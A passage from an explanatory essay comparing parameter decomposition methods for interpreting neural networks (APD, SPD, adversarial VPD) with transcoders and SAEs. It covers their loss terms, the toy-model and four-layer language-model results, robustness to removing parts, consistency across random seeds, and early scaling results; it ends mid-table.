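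*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists several reasons why APD was impractical. Splitting a model into a hundred parts took a hundred times the model's memory. Researchers had to choose $k$ in advance, although nobody knows how many parts a real model uses on an input. APD also found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings. It used gradients to estimate what would happen if a part were missing, and these estimates are often poor. Finally, the simplicity penalty shrank the parts, much as the usual sparsity penalty shrinks the latents of an SAE. In the superposition model, the parts came out about 10% too short.

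### Random removal

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses much smaller parts. It writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c} u_c^l\, (v_c^l)^{\top}$$

A subcomponent computes a single number from its input, the dot product $v_c \cdot x$, and outputs the vector $u_c$ scaled by that number. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which superposition requires. When a mechanism needs several subcomponents, perhaps in different layers, researchers have to group them afterwards. In the toy models, the groups were obvious. Bushnaq and colleagues later developed an algorithm to find such groups, but rarely used it because single subcomponents were usually clear enough.

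SPD also does away with gradient estimates and the fixed $k$. Each subcomponent has a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 on each input, which is a learned prediction of how far it can be removed. If $g$ is 0, removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. If $g$ is 1, all of it has to stay. During training, each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

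and the model runs with the weights $W'^{\,l} = \sum_c m_c^l\, u_c^l (v_c^l)^{\top}$. A subcomponent with $g = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, for example, has a mask of 0.6. SPD draws a new random $r$ for every subcomponent and penalises any difference between the masked model's output and the original's. Another penalty pushes every $g$ towards 0, so a subcomponent keeps a high causal importance only if the output suffers without it.

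Randomly masking the unneeded parts catches parts that cancel each other, which a test that removes them all together would miss. Suppose one part raises the model's score for the word "his" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so under that test both could have a causal importance of 0, even though the model uses both and losing either one alone would change the prediction a great deal. Random masks $r_A$ and $r_B$ shift the score by $5(r_A - r_B)$, which is almost never zero. Training therefore has to mark both parts as important or find a division of the weights without the cancellation.

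Random masks also prevent a decomposition from splitting a mechanism that needs two subcomponents into many more, a problem Bushnaq and colleagues describe. For example, two subcomponents, one for each axis, can exactly reproduce a matrix that copies any vector lying in a certain plane. A decomposition could instead use dozens of subcomponents that each point in a slightly different direction in the plane, and mark only the closest one as important on each input. It would then need one active subcomponent instead of two and still give nearly the right output. But random masks partly switch the others back on, which makes the output too long and turns it in the wrong direction.

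### What the toy models showed

SPD matched the true columns of the superposition model almost perfectly, both with five inputs in two dimensions and with forty in ten. The cosine similarity rounded to 1.000, and the lengths were within about 1%.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then made the problem harder by inserting an identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, in the middle of the model. Almost every input requires the whole matrix. In the smaller model it has a rank of two, so the correct decomposition has five subcomponents for the columns and two for the identity matrix that are nearly always in use. SPD found these seven and shrank its spare subcomponents to almost nothing, while APD failed. So SPD doesn't have to split a dense mechanism into sparse pieces, as a transcoder with enough latents would tend to do.

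Another model uses only 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, with each function spread over many neurons. SPD split the neurons' input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, which used the neurons in nearly the same way as the original model. It kept the output matrix as a single block of rank 50, needed on every input, whereas APD had split that matrix into 100 parts.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey say they did not know beforehand which answer was right for the output matrix. They think SPD's is more accurate and attribute APD's to a badly chosen $k$. However, SPD also split the block into about 100 pieces when they set the penalty on causal importance too high. They could tell this setting was bad because the reconstruction error rose and the important subcomponents had values well below 1. Researchers can rely only on such warning signs when they decompose a language model,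 because nobody knows the right answer.

SPD also found mechanisms that spanned two or three layers, whereas APD had struggled with more than two. These results varied with the random seed.

### Removal by an adversary

Random masks test the typical combination of removals, which can be far less damaging than the worst one. Suppose a decomposition labels 100 parts unnecessary for an input, but half of them each raise a word's score by 0.1 and the other half each lower it by 0.1. With all of them switched on, the effects cancel. Random masks typically shift the score by only about 0.3, because most of the effects still cancel. But removing only the 50 parts that lower the score raises it by 5.

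This turned out to matter a great deal in language models. Without further measures, Bushnaq and colleagues could find combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal made the predictions worse than random guesses. Their adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) therefore trains against an optimiser that searches for the most damaging values of $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} = \max_{r}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x \mid W) \,\|\, f(x \mid W'(r))\big)$$

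A perfect search would be too strict, because even a good decomposition could fail it. In a model with superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise, and an optimiser could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find flaws that affect many texts and ignore chance effects in a single text, so during training they carry the values of $r$ over from one batch of text to the next and adjust them only three times per step.

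VPD also makes the parts add up to the weights exactly. SPD had only penalised the difference. VPD gives each matrix a delta component that contains whatever the subcomponents miss:

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c u_c^l\, (v_c^l)^{\top}$$

The delta component can be a complicated, high-rank matrix, so computation could easily be hidden in it. To discourage this, the method fixes the delta component's causal importance at 0, which lets the random and adversarial masks remove it at any time. A separate penalty keeps its entries small.

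The full training loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + 10^7\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The random term is the same KL divergence with random values of $r$. For the other terms, let $s_c = \sum_t g_{t,c}^{\,p}$ be the total causal importance of subcomponent $c$ over the $N$ token positions in a batch, and let $M$ be the number of weights in the decomposed matrices.

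| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c$ | Few subcomponents needed at each position |
| Frequency | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$ | No subcomponent needed more often than necessary |
| Delta | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l,i,j} (\Delta^l_{ij})^2$ | Little left for the delta components |

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. When $p$ is low, the importance term approximately counts the subcomponents whose causal importance is above zero.

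The frequency term is there because a rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed subcomponents that did one job when $v_c \cdot x$ was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The importance term doesn't favor separating them, since one half or the other is needed just as often as the whole. The frequency term penalizes one subcomponent needed on half of all tokens more than two that are each needed on a quarter.

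### The decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to 24 weight matrices in their four-layer model, which has 67 million parameters. Each layer has four matrices in the attention part and two in the MLP. They left out the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end. It has about 39 million entries, so more than half of the model's parameters are outside the decomposition.

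The decomposition began with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 stayed alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical token position, about 205 have a causal importance above zero.

| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Alive after training | In use per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
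| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers, and a subcomponent of an MLP matrix contains 3,840. The 205 subcomponents in use at one position therefore contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or roughly 1% to 3% of the 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices. All 9,972 live subcomponents contain at least 15 million numbers. The decomposition makes the description of a single prediction much shorter, but it doesn't shorten the description of the whole model nearly as much.

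A separate neural network computes the causal importances. In SPD, each subcomponent had its own tiny network, whose only input was the number that the subcomponent computed from its own input. That isn't enough in a language model, because whether a subcomponent matters can depend on what happens elsewhere. For example, a key at one position has an effect only if a later position attends to it. VPD instead uses a single transformer, the type of network that language models are built on, with eight layers and a width of 2,048. It receives the inputs to all 24 matrices at every position in the text, including later ones. Its published dimensions imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model.

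The method aims at simple parts, so its need for such a large and unexplained network to select them is uncomfortable. The masks limit what this network can contribute. It can guarantee that a subcomponent stays on but can't force one off, since $r$ can always switch the subcomponent back on, so it can't easily produce the right output just by choosing a convenient combination of parts. The subcomponents are also fixed once training ends, so researchers can study them and remove them from the language model without the selecting network. But that network still determines which parts count as in use on a given text, so the figure of 205 depends on its output.

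Decomposing all of a model's weights takes a lot of compute, so Vigouroux and Sharkey use a narrower variant in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They look only for the parts that process chosen inputs and leave the rest in a single catch-all component.

### Parts that people can read

One subcomponent in the second layer's query matrix responds strongly to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems". But its causal importance is usually high only when a word like "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is a problem". It is usually low in "he was excited", even though the subcomponent responds strongly to "was".

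A query has an effect only when it matches a key. Bushnaq and colleagues found two key subcomponents that match this query. One responds to "it", and the other mainly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". Together they direct attention from the verb back to the earlier word, which probably helps the model predict what kind of text follows. Most of this happens in one attention head, with a smaller contribution from another. The mechanism is crude and sometimes directs attention to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

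Because a subcomponent is a piece of the model's weights, researchers can edit it directly. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that is active on the eyes of text emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its write direction to favour the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, roughly as expected from their interpretation of the subcomponent. Ordinary finetuning on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked an easy case.

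They also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", which it does with a probability of 0.586. To find which subcomponents this requires, they trained new causal importances for that one prediction, again with random and adversarial masks, which left 150. Two paths through these contribute most to the answer. One carries information about gender from "princess" to the position of "lost", through the attention part of the last layer. When they removed the final subcomponent on this path, the model's top prediction changed to "his". The other path starts at "lost", passes through subcomponents that respond to verbs, and raises the probability of a pronoun.

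Even here, not every subcomponent has one clear meaning. One on the gender path is active on women's names and text about women, but also in other contexts that seem mainly scientific.

When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the search using the causal importances directly as masks, only six subcomponents remained, almost exactly those on the two main paths. With these six, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the original model's, and they also worked for "The lady lost". But they are not a complete explanation. When an optimiser chose which of the other subcomponents to switch on, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six can't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. With the set of 150, the probability under this test was 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all 150, so most of the computation behind this one pronoun has been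 divided into parts but not explained.

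## Does making the parts sum exactly to the weights remove the residue?

An SAE leaves an error because its latents rarely add up to the exact activation vector. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) avoids this kind of error because its subcomponents and delta components add up to the original weight matrices by definition, so a model that uses all of them is the original model. But an explanation is only useful if it can leave out most of the parts, and leaving them out brings back the residue.

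### Exact but empty

The delta components that Bushnaq and colleagues added make the sum exact whatever the subcomponents are. If training failed completely and every subcomponent stayed at zero, then

$$\Delta^l = W^l - 0 = W^l$$

The parts would still sum exactly to the weights, but the decomposition would consist of 24 unexplained matrices. The delta component serves the same purpose for weights as an error node does for activations, except that VPD's masks can remove it.

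By the end of training, the average squared entry of the delta components was 0.0000024. The penalty on their size had a coefficient of ten million, so it still made up about 24.0 of the total training loss of 24.6.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out another trivial solution in their 2025 paper on stochastic parameter decomposition. If every subcomponent has a causal importance of 1 on every input, the masks never remove anything, so the output always matches the original model's. Only the penalty on causal importance rules this out.

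Singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, also gives an exact sum for any matrix:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The read directions $v_i$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the write directions $u_i$. Each $\sigma_i$ is the strength of one part, and $r$ is the rank of the matrix. The 24 matrices of the four-layer model give up to 18,432 parts. A typical input would use nearly all of them, because an activation vector is almost never at an exact right angle to a given direction. VPD needs about 205 parts at each position. These are selected by their effects on the rest of the model, which singular value decomposition does not take into account.

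Requiring the parts to sum to the weights has some value. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* distinguishes between matching a network's parameters and matching its behaviour. A substitute that reproduces the behaviour may have quite different weights. Parts that sum to the weights must also reproduce the behaviour when all of them are in use, but not necessarily when only some are.

### A lookup table that adds up

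Bushnaq and colleagues' lookup table, which has one made-up part for each training text, can satisfy the constraint too. The weights $\theta_x$ invented for text $x$ give the model's exact output on it, so $f(x \mid \theta_x) = f(x \mid \theta)$. These inventions won't add up to the real weights $\theta$, but one more part fixes that:

$$\theta_{\text{rest}} = \theta - \sum_x \theta_x$$

We can give $\theta_x$ a causal importance of 1 on its own text and 0 on all others, and give $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ 0 everywhere. The sum is now exact, but the invented parts still have nothing to do with how the model works.

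Removing the unneeded parts in different combinations still rules this decomposition out, because on text $x$ the masked model has the weights

$$\theta_x + \sum_{y \neq x} r_y\,\theta_y + r_{\text{rest}}\,\theta_{\text{rest}}$$

The output is right when every $r$ is 0, which leaves only $\theta_x$, and when every $r$ is 1, which restores the original weights. In between, the model runs on a meaningless mixture of memorised answers.

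Bushnaq and colleagues want robustness to removal so that explanations of single texts can combine into an explanation of the whole model. If the parts in a set $S_1$ explain the output on one text and those in $S_2$ explain it on another, the two sets together should work on both:

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big)$$

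and likewise for $x_2$. The lookup table fails here, because adding the weights invented for one text to those invented for another would probably ruin both answers.

Even together, VPD's conditions don't produce a single set of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. They suspect that there may be a range of equally faithful decompositions. If so, the basic parts that reductionists are looking for would depend partly on the random seed.

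### Neurons as ready-made parts

An MLP's own neurons are another exact decomposition. Each neuron reads one direction, applies a nonlinear function and writes one direction, and the MLP's output is the sum of what its neurons write. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* calls this description "perfectly accurate" but says it is too long and its parts are polysemantic.

Several researchers have recently disputed the claim about polysemantic neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand about 2% to 4%. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts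 and on what qualifies as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output rather than what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about who wrote one of the Gospels and the other about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

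If these findings hold up, the MLPs, at least, have always had an exact decomposition into readable parts, namely their neurons. But it is exact only if it keeps every neuron, including the thousands that are weakly active. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers raised the loss by 2.9%. The same proportional rise in the four-layer model would take its loss from 2.71 to 2.79, enough to cancel a large share of its training.

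The number of neurons is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Readable neurons would therefore do more to answer the objection that no simple parts exist than to answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about size.

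### Where the residue goes

VPD has the same gap between the full set of parts and the parts in use. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the four-layer model's loss with various subcomponents removed, always leaving out the delta components.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Loss increase | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | – | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
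| Unneeded ones reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| Causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| Causal importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.24 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its causal importance | 2.99 | 0.28 | 9.4% |
| Causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

Removing the delta components raises the loss by only 0.01, so the subcomponents together capture nearly everything in the 24 matrices that affects the predictions. But this requires using almost 10,000 subcomponents at every position. With only the 205 or so that VPD marks as needed, the model does about as well as it did 12% of the way through its training.

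So the residue is now mostly the combined effect of parts that VPD has found but marked as unneeded. The random masks remove half of each fully unneeded part on average, and they cause a little over half the damage of removing those parts completely. The 11.8% is close to the 10% that Gao and colleagues found for an SAE on GPT-4, although that SAE replaced one layer of a far larger model.

These increases are probably not directly comparable with the 0.32 to 0.42 that Bushnaq and colleagues reported for VPD when they compared it with transcoders. Those increases are larger, even though they came from replacing only the MLPs.

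### Why not train on the needed parts alone?

One could improve the 11.8% by running the model with only the needed parts during training and penalising any change in its output. Bushnaq and colleagues say they avoid this because it gives almost perfect reconstruction with little effort. The lookup table would get a perfect score on this measure.

The network that computes the causal importances would provide another way to cheat if masks couldn't switch unneeded subcomponents back on, because its selection of subcomponents could encode the answer. It receives the original model's activations, which contain plenty of information about what the model will predict. A choice of 205 subcomponents out of 9,972 can carry about 1,400 bits, and fewer than 16 bits are enough to identify any token in the vocabulary.

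VPD's training doesn't target the 11.8% figure, which makes it better evidence than a higher figure obtained by training for it directly. Training against an adversary seems to help the figure indirectly. Adding the adversary to an otherwise identical run improved the loss most when $r$ was small, which is when the masks remove nearly all of the unneeded parts.

### Searching for the worst removal

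The adversarial test keeps every needed part in place and searches for the most damaging way to remove the others. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it on 128 texts of 512 tokens each.

| Steps of the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random removal gives a divergence of about 0.24. After 20 steps of the search, the model's text is still not complete nonsense. A model that had learned nothing, and gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability whatever the input, would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than that, even though it still has every part that VPD identifies as necessary.

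A smaller case shows how much an explanation can depend on parts it supposedly doesn't need. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 subcomponents that produce this prediction on their own. Removing just two of them from the full model lowers the probability to 0.046, so some of them clearly matter. But the set of 14 fails completely when an adversary controls the other subcomponents. For the same prediction directly after "u", a set chosen to withstand an adversary contains 162 subcomponents.

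### Is interference the residue under another name?

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that full robustness is too strict a demand, because an adversary can exploit the slight interference from unused circuits. Suppose $n$ unused circuits each shift a token's score by a small amount $\epsilon$, half of them up and half down, with no pattern across texts. Then

$$\text{typical total} \approx \epsilon\sqrt{n}, \qquad \text{worst case} \approx \frac{\epsilon n}{2}$$

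The typical total assumes each circuit is equally likely to push up or down, independently of the others, while the worst case counts only the circuits that push up. For the roughly 9,800 live subcomponents that VPD doesn't need at a typical position, the worst case would be about 49 times the typical total.

They also argue that such removals would hardly ever happen in practice. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter for biology. That choice would be very unlikely to match the interference on a text about cooking, and even if it did, it would affect few other texts.

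This is a good argument against demanding complete robustness, but it is a weak excuse for the figures in the table. The adversary in that test had to use the same value of $r$ for a given subcomponent in all 128 texts. Bushnaq and colleagues imposed this rule so that the search would have to rely on systematic flaws. With tens of thousands of values to adjust, the search may still have exploited some chance patterns in the batch. But Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they expect that much more robustness is possible.

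The interference belongs to the residue if the explanation lists only the needed parts, because the explanation then leaves that behaviour out. Bushnaq and colleagues come close to accepting this in a footnote, where they grant that the inactive circuits are "somewhat" involved in the output and call the shorter description mostly faithful.

Still, this residue is better than an SAE's error, because researchers know which parts produce it and each part is a simple matrix whose contribution they can calculate. But there are thousands of these parts. A reductionist can fairly say that nothing irreducible is left over, while Hendrycks and Hiscott can reply that they described this kind of behaviour, which arises from a great many weak interactions.

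The unneeded parts also seem to contribute more than noise. Removing them raised the loss by 0.23, whereas removing random interference should slightly improve a model's predictions. Either some of them perform useful computation that VPD did not identify, or later layers depend on their average effect.

### Three directions in two dimensions

A more basic doubt is whether a network's mechanisms combine by addition at all. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* describes a hypothetical model that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons spread across several layers. The paper argues that a single vector in the space of all the weights would still implement this fact, and that subtracting the vector would leave the output unchanged wherever the model doesn't use the fact. The assumption that mechanisms work separately and sum to the weights is called weight linearity.

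A small example shows how it can fail. Take a matrix that multiplies every two-dimensional vector by 5, in a network that represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

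It seems natural to give each feature its own rank-one part of strength 5. Each part then handles its own feature correctly, but together they are too strong:

$$5\,v_1v_1^{\top} + 5\,v_2v_2^{\top} + 5\,v_3v_3^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 7.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 7.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Lowering the strength of each part to 10/3 makes the sum exact. But when the input is $v_1$, its own part now supplies only 3.33 of the required 5:

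$$M v_1 = \underbrace{\tfrac{10}{3}\,v_1}_{\text{own part}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{5}{3}\,v_1}_{\text{other two parts}} = 5\,v_1$$

The other two parts supply the missing third of the output, so producing the full output takes all three parts. Removing only one of those two would also turn the output about 19 degrees away from the correct direction. The problem grows with the number of features. With forty feature directions spread evenly in ten dimensions, each part would supply only a quarter of its own feature's output.

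A transcoder wouldn't have this difficulty, because its latents don't have to add up to the matrix. It could use three latents that each write at strength 5. On the input $v_1$, the other two latents read −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the one active latent gives the exact answer. But when the first two features occur together, the transcoder's output is only half as strong as it should be. The transcoder therefore appears to treat all inputs alike, as the matrix does, only while features occur one at a time.

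Defenders of parameter decomposition usually reply that $M$ is one component and shouldn't be split into three. This seems right, because multiplying by 5 is a single operation that applies equally to all three features, and no change to the matrix would switch it off for one of them and leave it intact for the other two. Stochastic parameter decomposition produced a similar result for the identity matrix in its toy model, where it found two subcomponents that nearly every input needs.

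By this reply, however, any mechanisms that fail to add up could count as one larger component. In the extreme case, the whole model would be a single component with no residue. Researchers can therefore defend an exact sum this way only if they also report how large the components are and how many each input needs.

Nonlinear functions make the assumption harder to defend, because parts add up before such a function but not after it. Suppose a neuron outputs whatever part of its input exceeds 1. If one mechanism sends it 1.5 and an unrelated one sends it 0.8, the output is 1.3. Without the unrelated mechanism the output would be 0.5, and the unrelated mechanism alone would produce 0. If most neurons receive such mixed inputs, a decomposition has to mark nearly everything as needed or accept errors. VPD uses only 205 parts, which suggests that the four-layer model isn't that entangled, though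 some of its loss increase may come from this effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet explained how subcomponents combine at the neurons. Their attribution graphs show which subcomponents influence which others, but nobody could compute the model's output from the graphs alone. A preliminary analysis suggests that the interactions between subcomponents may be simpler than the worst case.

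Reductionism could still be true even if weight linearity were false for language models. One set of weights might perform mechanisms A and B without C, and another might perform C alone, even though the two sets don't add up to the original weights. The mechanisms would then be separable, but a method that requires an exact sum couldn't represent them properly. Some researchers have already dropped this constraint. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) does so, and reports that VPD's penalties for exact sums and safe removal had mixed or negative effects.

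## How does parameter decomposition compare with transcoders, and does it scale?

For a closer comparison than the one with GPT-4's SAE, Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders and CLTs on their own four-layer model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and compared the loss increase at equal numbers of active parts. VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder, provided the transcoders were trained as usual to reproduce the MLP outputs.

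### Counting the active parts

The comparison depends on what counts as one part, so Bushnaq and colleagues counted in three ways. Suppose that 16 parts are active in every module, where a module is one layer of a transcoder or one weight matrix in VPD. Their model's dimensions then give these averages:

| | Per-layer transcoder | CLT | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per module | 16 | 16 | 16 |
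| Active parts per MLP output | 16 | 40 | 32 |
| Numbers in the active parts, per MLP | 24,576 | 43,008 | 122,880 |

The three methods look equally simple when their parts are counted per module. But VPD splits each MLP into two matrices, so it uses 32 parts to produce one output, and a CLT latent in the first layer contributes to four outputs. A VPD subcomponent is also larger than a transcoder latent, because it connects the residual stream's 768 dimensions to 3,072 neurons.

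VPD came out ahead on all three counts, even the count of parameters, which disadvantages it most. But none of the counts is entirely fair. Each transcoder latent has its own nonlinear function, so a list of active latents fully describes the substitute for an MLP, while a list of VPD's subcomponents omits how they combine at the model's neurons. The counts also omit the large network that selects VPD's subcomponents, but include the weights that a transcoder uses to select its latents.

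VPD also had the advantage of training on the model's output, which had helped Braun and colleagues' SAEs too. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the output as well, VPD's lead disappeared, but those transcoders failed once the researchers changed the transcoders' inputs.

### Feature splitting

VPD's masks should discourage feature splitting, in which a growing dictionary breaks broad latents into narrow ones. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. Every run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens. (The total of 9,972 for the main run uses a looser threshold.) Transcoders, by contrast, kept nearly all their latents in use when the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000.

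The researchers also checked how many latents in a small dictionary had more than one match in a larger one. They counted two latents as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the version eight times larger. For VPD, the share was 2.7% for the same increase in size.

The 2.7% figure makes VPD look better than it should, because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run. Even between runs of the same size, the best match for an output direction has an average similarity of 0.48, just below the cutoff. The contrast with transcoders held for cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7, but the flat number of live subcomponents is better evidence because it doesn't depend on matching.

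The loss and the number of active subcomponents also stayed about the same across the four runs, so extra capacity did not shrink VPD's residue. Larger SAEs and CLTs do leave less unexplained, even if part of the gain comes from feature splitting. VPD will have to improve in some other way, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a better adversary and a better network for selecting subcomponents.

### Readable above a threshold

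Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to compare how readable the parts are. They showed a language model several passages that activate the same part, along with one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

VPD's scores improved greatly when the researchers counted a subcomponent as active only if its causal importance was above 0.1. With this threshold, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained on MLP outputs and better than transcoders trained on the final output. The researchers defend the threshold by noting that removing the weaker subcomponents barely affects the loss.

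That defence is fair if the aim is to describe what usually matters to the prediction. But the low scores without the threshold suggest that the judge could not recognise a pattern in the weak activations, so a readable label covers only part of a subcomponent's activity.

### Do different runs find the same parts?

If a model has one true set of parts, a method that finds them should find the same ones with a different random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and matched every part to the most similar one in another run.

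| Parts compared | Average cosine similarity of best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on MLP outputs | 0.81 |
| CLT, trained on MLP outputs | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| CLT, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

The gap between 0.28 and 0.81 overstates the difference, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is a product:

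$$\cos\left(u v^{\top},\, u' v'^{\top}\right) = \cos(u, u')\,\cos(v, v')$$

The product of two moderate match scores is therefore low. Bushnaq and colleagues instead compare transcoder latents with VPD's single directions. This is fairer, but 0.48 and 0.52 are still far below 0.81.

Much of the remaining gap seems to come from training on the model's final output. Transcoders trained that way agree slightly less across seeds than VPD's directions do, and Braun and colleagues found the same inconsistency in end-to-end SAEs. Requiring a transcoder to reproduce each MLP's output leaves fewer possible solutions.

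Vigouroux and Sharkey list several other reasons why runs might disagree, including that some mechanisms have a rank above one. If a mechanism acts on a whole plane, any two directions that span the plane can represent it, so each run may find a different pair. Grouping the subcomponents into larger components should then restore the agreement, but when Bushnaq and colleagues did this, the similarity rose only to 0.32. They hadn't tuned the grouping carefully, so this explanation may account for more of the disagreement than the test suggests.

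Another possible reason is that the query and key directions in an attention layer drift together. If both rotate the same way, they still match and the attention pattern hardly changes. Adversarial removal should prevent this, because a rotated key also has to work with the original query. But Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently found that the write directions of query and key matrices were less stable than the rest.

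In reply, Bushnaq and colleagues repeat their suspicion that many decompositions are equally faithful. They argue that networks learn well partly because many weight settings work equally well, and consider consistency desirable but less important than faithfulness.

This reply is reasonable, and consistency across seeds would not prove that the parts are real. The lookup latent in Olah's toy transcoder, for example, would probably reappear with every seed, because it lowers the loss on the repeated data. But the reply weakens the same paper's claim that components with VPD's intended properties are strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms. If many different sets of components have those properties, finding one doesn't show that the network uses that set. A reductionist can accept this, since a model may be fully decomposable in more than one way.

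### Larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" when they announced VPD. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues reported much less encouraging results. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models (GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen-3-8B) and compared VPD with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

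ASPD also uses rank-one parts, but it pairs each one with a latent of an SAE. When latent $c$ is active, it switches on the part $u_c v_c^{\top}$, so the reconstructed output of the matrix is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}} u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

Training minimises both the error in this output and the SAE's reconstruction error. VPD instead decomposes a matrix using changes in the model's final predictions, which are many layers away in a deep model. Cao and colleagues suspected a more local signal would work better, so they also tried adding the error in the matrix's output to VPD's training loss.

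Their remaining competitor was a transcoder for a single matrix, in which a part's read direction also determines whether the part is active. They argue that such a transcoder is itself a form of parameter decomposition. This is fair for a single matrix if the parts don't have to add up to the weights, because the output in both methods is then a sum of rank-one parts that switch on and off.

The table gives intruder detection scores, where 0.20 is chance.

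| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
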